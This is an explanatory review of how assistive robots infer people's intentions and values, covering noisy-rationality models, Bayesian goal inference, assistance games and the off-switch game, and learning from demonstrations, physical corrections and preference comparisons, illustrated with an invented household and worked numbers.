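# How assistive robots learn what people value and when to help unasked

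## What it means for a robot to learn values and infer intentions

Assistive robots help people with everyday tasks such as eating, cooking, dressing and getting around. *Helping People Through Space and Time* (2022), a review of more than 200 papers, describes such a robot as autonomous in its actions but subordinate in its goals, meaning that it works out how to move to achieve a goal the person has set. The robot therefore has to find out what the person wants, which people seldom say explicitly. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate this from what people do and say, and some now build robots that act on these estimates without being asked.

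In an invented household, Ana lives alone and has weak hands. Every morning she makes breakfast and takes her pills with it, while a mobile robot with one arm stands by. The robot can fetch, carry, pour and open jars. Right now Ana is reaching up towards a shelf of mugs.

Ana's intention is what she is trying to do now, which is to make a cup of tea, and it ends once the tea is made. Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues (2022), in *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, treat an intention as a mental state that a person expresses through goal-directed actions, an idea they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The robot's camera detects only her arm and the shelf, so the robot has to infer her intention. A preference is Ana's ranking of particular ways of doing a task. For example, she would rather the robot carried a full mug low over the table than at shoulder height. A value is something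 that matters to her across tasks and after the tea is made, such as doing things for herself while she still can, or keeping her medical affairs private.

A robot can know one of these without knowing the others. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) point out in *RobotValues* that a person who turns off a light may be saving energy or helping a baby outside the picture fall asleep. If Ana struggles with a jar, the robot can be quite sure that she intends to open it and still not know whether she would welcome or resent help.

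### Why a list of instructions falls short

Ordinary instructions leave out much of what the listener needs. If Ana gave the robot a list, such as mug at eight, milk from the fridge and pills after eating, it might be enough only on a morning that went exactly to plan. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who sets three plates on a table and then asks for the forks and knives. A human helper brings three of each, though the request doesn't give the number. The paper compares two programs on 25 problems in a simulated household with a simulated person. One interprets the request in light of the person's likely goal, and the other goes by the words alone. The literal program's plans were 1.48 times as long and took 1.54 times as much effort from the person.

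The roboticists Patel and Chernova (2026) argue in *Robots That Take Initiative* that instructing a robot in every action does not scale, partly because handing out tasks can itself be a burden. If Ana wrote instructions to cover the day the milk runs out, the day her hands are worse than usual and the week her sister comes to stay, writing them would take longer than making the tea.

Sometimes two things Ana cares about conflict, and completing the task does not resolve the conflict. Han and colleagues describe a robot that finds spilled water in a hallway and a woman crouched against the wall, crying. It can mop the floor or try to comfort her. They assembled 8,707 household scenes of this kind, with computer-generated images, and used them to test ten vision-language models, the AI models that increasingly serve as planners for household robots. When prompted to prioritize a value that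 conflicted with their default choice, the models picked the wrong action about 80% of the time on average. The test involved no physical robots or residents, so it is weak evidence about homes. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that Ana could simply tell the robot "privacy first" and expect it to comply.

### Values as weights on features

To compute with values, researchers usually write down a reward function, a rule that scores robot behaviour. In its common form it is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is some measurable aspect of what happens, scaled here from 0 to 1:

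reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

The φs (phi) are the features, and the θs (theta) are the weights, which represent the person's values. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use this form for a robot arm that carries a cup. They also subtract a term for the effort the person spends pushing the arm, because the person would like the job done without having to step in.

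Suppose the robot can carry Ana's mug in two ways, and that three features describe them. The numbers are made up.

| Way of carrying | Cup upright | Close to table | Fast | Score, Ana's weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | Score, her son's weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and fast | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Low and slow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Mother and son agree about spilling but rank the two motions in opposite order because their other weights differ. A person's weights determine their ranking, but many different weights can produce the same ranking. Any weights that count closeness to the table for more than about five-sevenths as much as speed would put "low and slow" first. The robot also can't learn from this ranking how much Ana minds a tilted cup, because both motions keep it equally level. To work out the weights, it has to see choices between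 motions that differ in the features being weighed.

Losey and colleagues stress that only the person knows the weights, which differ between people and can change from task to task and even from day to day. They also distinguish between doing the task wrongly, such as tilting the cup so far that the coffee will spill, and doing it in a way this person doesn't like, such as carrying the cup too high. The person has a reason to push the robot's arm in either case.

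In most of this work, a designer chooses the features beforehand and the robot learns only their weights. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that no choice of weights can express a preference that depends on a missing feature. If Ana objects to the arm passing close to her face but no feature measures that distance, the robot will attribute her pushes to something else, perhaps speed.

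Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score cannot represent values a person has no settled way of trading off against each other. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. Carrying a mug looks like one of those tasks, but deciding whether to take over Ana's pills may well not be, because it sets her safety against her independence.

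### From a reach to a goal

A robot that watches Ana also needs a model of how wants lead to actions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the history: reward learning began with the idea that one can recover a person's objective by observing optimal behaviour, and the field then moved quickly to a more forgiving assumption. Under the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, people choose better actions more often, but not always:

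P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The left side is the probability that someone with a given goal takes a given action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right side by its total over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If Ana can reach only for a mug or a bowl, and reaching for the mug is one unit better, she reaches for the mug half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

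*LESS is More* (Bobu and Scobee, 2020) notes that the formula comes from econometrics, where it described choices among separate options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification for applying it to people who settle for good enough. The justification assumes only that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the noisily rational model requires the fewest further assumptions (it has maximum entropy). Its β falls as the accepted shortfall grows.

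Bayes' rule then turns the model round, from goals and their likely actions to an action and its likely goals:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to Ana's possible goals. Suppose that, based on past mornings, it assigns 0.5 to tea, 0.3 to cereal and 0.2 to soup, which she sometimes drinks from a mug. Now she reaches for a mug.

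| Goal | Belief before | Chance of this reach, given the goal | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Cereal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Soup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.49, and dividing each by 0.49 gives the last column. (The third column need not add up to 1, since each entry is a probability given a different goal.) After one reach, the probability of tea has risen from 0.5 to about 0.82. The probabilities in the last column are the starting point for interpreting Ana's next action.

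A robot can help before it is certain what a person wants. Suppose there is a 0.82 chance that the person wants tea and a 0.12 chance that they want soup. Fetching a teabag has a 0.82 chance of being useful, but filling the kettle has a 0.94 chance because both tea and soup need hot water. The program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals the person might still have.

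Learning values uses the same rule, with weights in place of goals. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible weights θ and shifts probability towards those that make the person's behaviour likely. The main difference is the time scale, since a goal may last five minutes and a set of weights should carry over to other mornings.

Psychologists proposed this kind of inference as an account of how people understand each other. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) modelled an observer who assumes that others act more or less rationally and reasons backwards from their actions to their goals. The three called this inverse planning in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, even a single observed action can change an observer's estimate,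 and models of this type can closely match the judgments of human observers, though this doesn't show how often those judgments are right.

The robot's inference depends heavily on β. Suppose that Ana's only options are to reach for the mug or not, and the robot's designer doubles β. The same reach now raises the robot's belief that she wants tea to about 0.93. The evidence hasn't changed, but the robot now assumes that Ana makes fewer mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports, from both theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from the person's behaviour helps.

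People also make systematic errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that she does not much want the larger one. In the paper's simulations, whether the robot used the right model mattered far more than which kind of irrationality the person had. The later work found that a noisy model with a learned β can approximate many systematic biases, but the 2021 comparison held β fixed at 10, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Bobu and Scobee raise a separate concern, that choosing an arm's path through space is unlike choosing from a list of distinct options. Their alternative model accounts for how close paths lie to one another, and it explained people's behaviour better in a user study.

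### Help that nobody asked for

Proactive assistance is help that the robot starts without an explicit request, while reactive assistance waits for one. Some papers define "proactive" more narrowly. In *Anticipation and Proactivity*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu call a robot anticipatory if it accepts what it predicts the person will do and prepares for it, and proactive only if it tries to get the person to do something else. By their definitions, filling Ana's kettle is anticipation and warning her off the wrong pills is proactivity. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) still uses the word for guiding people's actions. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a systematic review, uses it more broadly for any offer of help without a command, which is the meaning that fits Ana's kitchen.

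Patel and Chernova sort assistance by what the robot lacks. They distinguish a person's goal from her policy, which is the rule she uses to choose her next action given the goal and the situation.

- Level 0, reactive assistance: the robot knows both. Ana has asked for help with tea and always goes through the same steps in the same order.
- Level 1, collaborative proactive assistance: the robot knows the goal but not the policy. It knows she is making tea, and has to work out from past behaviour whether she gets the milk before or after the kettle boils.
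- Level 2, unprompted proactive assistance: the robot knows neither. It has only the state of the kitchen and a record of what has happened there.

Patel and Chernova think a robot can realistically know the exact goal only in industrial settings such as repetitive assembly, which puts most household help at level 2. The levels don't quite fit speech, though. Someone who asks for "the forks and knives" reveals part of a goal, which falls somewhere between levels 1 and 2.

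The robot in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) illustrates level 2. It watches one person at a desk stocked with cereal, bowls, milk and drinks. Using camera images and a memory of the person's past activities, it may bring something they are likely to need, put away something they have finished with, or do nothing. It must leave alone any object the person is holding. Some unprompted help doesn't depend on inferring what a person currently intends. Buyukgoz and colleagues distinguish opening a door for someone about to walk through it from recommending an umbrella because rain is forecast. Similarly, if Ana's pills will run out on Friday, a robot can tell her on Wednesday, whatever she is doing.

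To judge whether such help is any good, Patel and Chernova compare what happened with what would have happened had the robot not been there:

net help = ΔV − ΔC

ΔV is the change in the total value of the goals that Ana completes. ΔC is the change in the total cost of everyone's actions, including the robot's, though researchers often set the robot's own costs to zero. Suppose the robot opens a jar, saving Ana 4 units of effort, but then leaves her pill box on the wrong shelf, and she spends 3 units looking for it. She eats the same breakfast either way, so ΔV is 0, ΔC is −1, and the robot has helped by 1. Now suppose she also uses her spare strength to water the plants, which she would otherwise have skipped. Watering them is worth 3 to her and takes 1 unit of effort, so ΔV becomes 3, ΔC becomes 0, and the robot has helped by 3.

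Because of the comparison, the robot gets no credit for things Ana would have managed anyway, and any mess it makes counts against it. The weakness is in the costs. Patel and Chernova allow them to include preference and enjoyment as well as effort, so if Ana likes making her own tea, a robot that makes it for her may be taking something away. But those quantities are personal and hard to measure, and Patel and Chernova give almost every action the same cost in their own simulated trials. *Helping People Through Space and Time* treats the person's autonomy as paramount, but in this formula autonomy counts only if somebody has included it in the values or the costs.

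Researchers disagree about how a robot should work out the right help from Ana's reach. Some would have it infer her values from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. Some of this work uses assistance games, in which the human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows. Others think Ana must also learn what the robot has understood. Researchers who work on anticipation have the robot either infer what she is doing now or learn her routines and act ahead of them. Advocates of shared control would leave the choice with her and combine her input with the robot's planning to determine the motion. Researchers also disagree about whether behaviour and feedback reveal what a person values, whether people want help they did not ask for, whose values the robot should follow when relatives and carers have their own views, and when it should act, ask or wait. The evidence comes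 from simulations, laboratory studies and trials in real homes, and a good result in one of these does not guarantee the same result in another.

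## Inferring a person's values from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Suppose Ana's robot is deciding whether to rearrange her pill boxes. It estimates a 0.6 chance that she would find the new order easier, which has a value of 10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that she would no longer be able to find anything, which has a value of −10. The robot can rearrange the boxes, leave them alone, or tell her its plan and let her decide.

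| Robot's choice | If she would like it (0.6) | If she would not (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Leave the boxes alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and let her decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Proposing the change works better because Ana knows which case she is in and stops the robot only when the change would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved the general result in *The Off-Switch Game* for a person who can refuse by switching the robot off. If she always allows what is good for her and stops what is bad, a robot that serves her interests never does worse by leaving the decision to her. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad for her, though the advantage shrinks to zero as it becomes certain which. The best reason to treat a person's values as a hidden objective is that uncertainty about that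 objective gives the robot an incentive to watch her, let her interfere, and learn from it when she does.

The result depends on Ana being a good judge. If she gives the right answer with probability p, proposing is worth 0.6 × 10 × p − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − p), or 10p − 4. That beats going ahead only if p is above 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a bad judge in a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. They add that this exception concerns the person's reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, so Ana's weak hands do not justify overruling her.

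*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics. It also calls two of the original assumptions, bell-shaped beliefs and noisily rational people, typically unrealistic. The original payoffs also include no penalty for making the person answer, so a robot that checked with Ana about every mug would look ideal in that model.

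### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the general form of the problem, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot start with a state of the world and a set of reward parameters θ, both drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior probability of each possible θ. At every step, both see the current state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Together they try to maximize the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for somewhat less.

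Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that recovers a reward function from someone's roughly optimal behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using the older method directly. The first is that a robot that watches Ana make coffee and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. The cooperative game fixes this by giving the robot the permanent aim of serving her reward. The second flaw is that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she will not show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate.

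An example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples shows how teaching arises. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her immediate reward, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

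In this example, the person teaches only because the robot's later output counts towards her reward, and the robot learns only because it can't raise that reward otherwise. In the best solution to this game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a pure expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

All of the paper's experiments were simulations in which a program played the human. The program steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run, and the robot then acted on what it had learned. In one illustrated example, an expert program went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little else, while a teaching program visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching runs. The result shows what a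 person could gain by teaching well, but the experiments didn't test whether people teach this way.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only its belief about θ, not the full history of both players' actions, which makes the problem far easier but still difficult. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier small-scale studies used small grid worlds and about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while the paper's own environment has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰.

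*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which the person and the robot take turns, and the person's best action depends on what the robot currently believes. Ana would therefore also have to keep track of the robot's belief while attending to her breakfast. The solution in the 2016 paper also assumes that the players agreed on a joint strategy in advance, which that paper calls infeasible in reality. A household may also contain more than one person with their own reward, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case.

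Most methods that people have tried on real robot arms therefore keep the hidden reward but drop the rest of the game, so the person acts and only the robot infers. These methods differ mainly in what the person has to do.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration takes the most effort from the person, who performs the whole task or guides the robot's arm through it. Inverse reinforcement learning then searches for weights that would make the demonstrated path a good choice. Again, many sets of weights fit, including all zeros, which gives every path the same score. Early methods chose the set that scored the demonstration above the alternatives by the widest margin. Bayesian methods instead assign a probability to every possible set of weights.

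If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two ways of acting that produce the same feature totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The robot can therefore look for weights whose best paths match the person's totals on average. If Ana carries the mug at an average height of 0.3 and an average speed of 0.4, the robot looks for weights whose best paths have those averages.

The choice of β, which sets how reliable the robot assumes the person to be, also matters here. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a teaching program worked best when the robot assumed the person was moderately reliable. A robot that assumed the person acted randomly learned nothing from the demonstration, while one that assumed the person acted perfectly could not distinguish between the many weights that predicted the same perfect path.

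Demonstrations also provide little information about situations the person didn't think to show, so *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests, on a real robot arm, whether explanations from the robot lead people to give more useful demonstrations. Giving demonstrations poses a more basic difficulty for Ana, who has a robot carry full mugs because she has trouble carrying them herself.

### Physical corrections

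Ana may still be able to nudge an arm that is already moving. Robots have usually treated such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so Ana would have to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and others argued in conference papers from 2017 and 2018 that the robot should learn from the push, because people often push on purpose. Losey and colleagues combine and extend those papers.

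Their robot starts by planning the best path under its current weights. When Ana pushes, it bends that path in the direction of her force, keeping the two ends fixed and spreading the change smoothly over the neighbouring points. It takes the bent path as the one she would have preferred and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + step × (features of the corrected path − features of the robot's path)

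The robot then plans the whole path again. The rule chooses weights that maximize how far the corrected path's score exceeds the score of the robot's own path, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula. A weaker penalty gives a larger step.

Suppose the features are the length of the path and the height of the cup, and the weights start at (−1, 0). The robot wants a short path and doesn't care about height. Its path has features (1.0, 0.6). Ana pushes the arm down, which also makes the route slightly longer, so the corrected path has features (1.1, 0.3). With a step of 0.5, the update is

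(−1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.1, −0.3) = (−0.95, −0.15)

The robot now counts height against a path, as Ana intended. But the weight on length has changed too, although she objected only to the height. The robot's estimate of how much she minds detours has dropped slightly, so it may take a needlessly long route on another errand.

After one update, the robot's own path scores −1.04 and Ana's scores −1.09, so the robot would still choose its own if these were the only two paths. Two more corrections of the same size would put Ana's path ahead. In practice, the robot applies the rule at every time step while she is pushing, so one push can produce several updates.

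The 2018 refinement updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Height changed by 0.3 and length by 0.1, so the weights become (−1, −0.15), with the weight on length unchanged. This works only if the features are on comparable scales. It also assumes that a person corrects one feature at a time.

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both rules produced the same behaviour. When she tended to pull the cup towards her body by accident, she had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated all features at once, and 3.56 if it updated one at a time. When the robot updated all features at once, she spent part of the run undoing what she had taught it by mistake.

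They then ran two laboratory studies with a real seven-jointed arm. The first tested whether learning from pushes is worthwhile. Ten people pushed the arm to correct it when it tilted the cup it was carrying, held the cup too high, or passed over a laptop. Participants used less force, spent less time pushing and got paths closer to the target with the learning robot than with impedance control. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, against 1.70 for the robot using impedance control. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

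The second study compared the two update rules with twelve people. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time led to more accurate final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, that rule protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less well. In both tasks it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants said they had less to undo. The two rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed.

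The worked example suggests one reason for the mixed result. The accidental change to the length weight also made Ana's path look better, so it helped on this trip even though it could hurt on the next. Losey and colleagues expect most real tasks to involve several features that need correcting, which would favour the more cautious rule, but their studies used only two or three.

In both studies, the researchers chose the "preference" and showed people the path to teach, because they had no other way to check the learned weights. The experiments therefore show that a robot can recover an assigned preference from pushes, but not whether it would recover Ana's own. They also leave open whether pushing would suit her, since the participants were 18 to 34 years old and nearly all had technical backgrounds.

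The method also gives up the assistance game's option of acting to learn more about the weights. To work in real time, the robot keeps a single best guess at them and plans as though it will learn their true values at the next step.

Ana could give spoken corrections without using her hands. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people watched a simulated arm and told it what to change, and its reward function updated after every remark. The researchers used a simulation because some of the competing methods made the physical arm move erratically. They later combined the recorded remarks with experts' demonstrations on a real arm and did the learning offline. The paper's method learned the intended reward and kept it, while the others got worse as they picked up irrelevant features.

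### Comparisons

The robot can also show Ana two ways of carrying the mug and ask which she prefers. The noisily rational model, applied to just two options, gives the logistic choice formula:

P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

In the earlier example, "low and slow" scored 0.85 under Ana's weights and "high and fast" scored 0.62. With β at 10, she picks the low path about 91% of the time. Someone with her son's weights would pick it about 21% of the time. If the robot initially assigns each set of weights a probability of 0.5 and she picks the low path, the probability it assigns to Ana's weights rises to 0.81.

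That was a good question to ask, and many others would have been useless. As *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes, one answer provides only one bit of information, so researchers have the robot choose its questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) gives a rule for this:

information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

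Entropy measures both kinds of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The person's uncertainty is an average over the weights she might have. For a robot that is torn between Ana's weights and her son's, with β still at 10, the rule gives these values:

| Pair of motions | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical low paths | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
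| Cup upright (0.9) or badly tilted (0.1), otherwise alike | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Low and slow, or high and fast | 0.989 | 0.595 | 0.394 |

The robot can't predict the answer to the first question, but only because Ana would be guessing. It can predict the answer to the second, since mother and son feel the same about spills. Only the third question separates the two sets of weights. The rule favours questions that the person finds easy to answer and the robot finds hard to predict. An older rule, called volume removal, picks the question whose answer would rule out the most possible weights. It doesn't weigh the robot's uncertainty against the person's, so it can choose pairs that people struggle to tell apart.

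Ana has to wait while the robot computes the best pair to ask about. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) has the robot prepare several questions together. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, explains that each question then arrives sooner, but the robot needs more of them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) covers questions that ask for a ranking of several options or an answer on a scale, and also covers rewards that change over time.

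A weighted sum of features keeps the choice of questions manageable but can't express every preference. The 2020 paper on Gaussian processes replaces the sum with a flexible curve fitted to the answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes the same rule for choosing questions practical for neural networks. Both kinds of model could represent a preference such as "low, unless the cat is on the table", where the effect of one feature depends on another.

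### When a person steps in

A correction contains information that the update rule for pushes doesn't use. If Ana watches the arm for six seconds and then grabs it, she presumably found the first few seconds acceptable and the last one less so. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) create comparisons from the motion before and after the takeover, without asking the person any questions.

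The method assumes that she prefers her corrected path after the takeover to the one the robot was about to take. One version compares the two paths as wholes, and another divides each into 30 points and compares them point by point. For the time before the takeover, one hypothesis is that she found each moment of the robot's behaviour worse than the last, and the other is that she found it improved up to some peak and then declined. A small neural network learns to score the robot's behaviour so that the scores agree with these comparisons.

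The data came from an earlier laboratory study described in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026). In that study, 120 people from a university community supervised a real robot arm through 7,435 episodes and made 3,585 corrections. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their feedback and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. The robot actually followed preset waypoints, and everyone received the full bonus. Wang used 876 of the corrections, excluding those made in the last tenth of a movement.

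Since the true values are hidden, the paper tests the learned scores in two indirect ways. In one test, the program had to work out where on the table the person wanted the object. The error measure was KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the target exactly. Point-by-point comparisons gave an error of 0.073, against 0.703 for comparisons of whole paths. With a weighted sum in place of the neural network, the point-by-point error was 1.574. In the other test, the program had to predict how soon the person would step in. Here the steady-decline hypothesis did best, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds, against 1.18 for point-by-point comparisons. (These figures come from the stage at which the researchers were choosing between versions of the model.)

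Wang concludes that the moments before and after a takeover provide complementary information. A model that combined them did well on both tests, including on people whose data was not used to train it. But a model that used steady decline alone was statistically indistinguishable from the combined model on both tests, so the results do not establish that a robot needs both sources. Shuffling the order of the scores before a takeover made five of the six models worse at predicting its timing, which supports the idea that people react to a change over time.

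The design limits how far these results apply to Ana. The model was trained with the correct goals, which a robot in her kitchen would not have. Its success on unseen participants also suggests that it learned what people have in common, while her robot mostly needs to learn how she differs from others. The evaluation was offline, meaning that the program made predictions about a fixed record of behaviour, and no robot has yet used these learned scores to decide how to move.

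### Feedback on household chores

Comparisons and pushes suit single movements, but preferences about chores such as tidying a table are easier to put into words, and some recent systems store them as text. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) replace the numerical reward with text in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*. They object that comparison methods need large amounts of data from many people and so learn shared preferences instead of individual ones. The rules for choosing questions partly address this objection by reducing the number of questions each person must answer.

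Li and colleagues presented a method called in-context learning from human feedback at the 2025 robotics conference IROS. "In-context" means that what the robot has learned is included in a language model's prompt, while the model itself stays the same. Feedback comes from direct instructions and from adjustments a person makes in passing. If Ana unstacks the plates the robot has just stacked, the model tries to describe her preference in a sentence, which it saves for later chores. When these notes grow too long for the prompt, the model condenses them into more general ones. A separate program calculates exact positions for the objects. If a plan is physically impossible, the language model receives a description of the failure and plans again.

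The researchers built a test set of 15 household activities with 1,596 objects, and gave each type of chore a default preference, such as laying everything flat on the table. Their main comparison used simulated tables with 5 to 10 objects and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model already dated by 2025. They removed the parts of the method that learn preferences and measured the difference.

| Objects on the table | Measure | With in-context learning | Without |
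|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and cylinders | Similarity of learned to true preference (at most 1) | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Boxes and cylinders | Score for applying it to new scenes | 85.48 | 66.67 |
| Everyday items | Similarity of learned to true preference (at most 1) | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Everyday items | Score for applying it to new scenes | 93.33 | 89.02 |

The method identified the preference far better in both cases, but with everyday items this made little difference to the final arrangement. This is probably because language models can already predict how people usually arrange plates and cups, but have no similar information about boxes and cylinders. If so, households with more unusual habits would benefit more. Li and colleagues noticed that many common preferences were already built into the model, and chose more distinctive ones for their later simulations.

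As the number of objects grew, the model's plans became less logical and sometimes included actions that did not exist, particularly without in-context learning. The scores for applying a preference are averages of an automatic measure and people's ratings of pictures of the result. Li and colleagues don't report how many people gave ratings. They also had a real arm tidy a table, first without any preference, then with one a person had stated, and then in a new arrangement where it had to apply what it had learned. They present these runs as a demonstration and give no success rates.

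## Making the learning two-way

When Ana pushed the robot's arm down to lower her mug, the robot also wrongly inferred that she minds detours a little less than it had assumed. Ana can't see that mistake until a later errand takes longer than it should. If the robot had told her that it would keep the mug low and accept longer routes, she could have corrected it immediately.

The argument for two-way learning is that people teach better when they know what the robot has understood. The woman making paperclips and staples could teach well only because she knew how the robot would interpret her choice. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2020) solve the assistance game for a person who picks actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot that interprets her actions with that in mind. Their model assumes that she knows what the robot believes.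 Ana doesn't, so her robot would have to show her. A survey of robots that communicate their learning finds that this can improve people's teaching and increase their trust.

### Three scouts and a commander

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested the idea with a browser game. The player commands three simulated robot scouts that must cross a map of 20 by 20 tiles from one corner to the opposite one. Each tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes close. The scouts can also pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. Only the player knows how much each goal counts, given as four percentages that add up to 100. The scouts start by assuming 25% for each.

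In every round, each scout proposes a route and the player accepts or rejects it. The scout follows an accepted route as far as the terrain allows. If the player rejects the route, the scout makes a new plan with updated weights and carries it out without asking again, so the player cannot steer the scouts by rejecting routes until the right one comes up.

Robots that learn from comparisons usually ask whichever question would yield the most information. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because the most informative proposal is often the one the robot is least sure about, and a robot that keeps making such proposals looks unreliable. Their scouts instead propose the best plan under the current estimate of the weights, so the proposals reveal that estimate. If all three scouts walk past the suspicious devices, a player who cares about devices can tell that the estimate is wrong.

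### Learning from yes and no

With three proposals there are only eight possible replies per round, so the scouts use a two-part likelihood to learn quickly from this limited feedback.

The literal part uses the same logistic choice formula as comparisons, with β₁ in place of β. It compares the plans that include a proposal with the plans that leave it out, so the player is more likely to accept the proposal if the plans that include it score higher under her weights. The scouts treat the three proposals as separate choices and multiply the probabilities.

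The pedagogical part assumes that the player also wants to teach. She knows roughly how the scouts will adjust their weights after each possible reply, and she tends to choose the reply that brings them closest to the truth:

P(reply) ∝ exp(−β₂ × squared distance between the weights after that reply and the true weights)

A reply is therefore informative partly because she chose it over the other seven. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, where someone who says she likes warm coffee probably doesn't like it hot, or she would have said so.

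The scouts look for weights that make the reply likely under both parts, which gives this update:

new weights = old weights + η × g(reply) + 2β₂η² × (g(reply) − average g over all possible replies)

Here η (eta) is the step size, and g is the direction in which the literal part alone would move the weights. To find g, the scouts take the features of the option the player chose for each proposal, subtract the features they expected on average, add up the results and multiply by β₁. The average in the last term depends on the true weights, which the scouts don't know, so they use the result of the literal update instead. Finally, they adjust the weights so that they are all positive and add up to 1.

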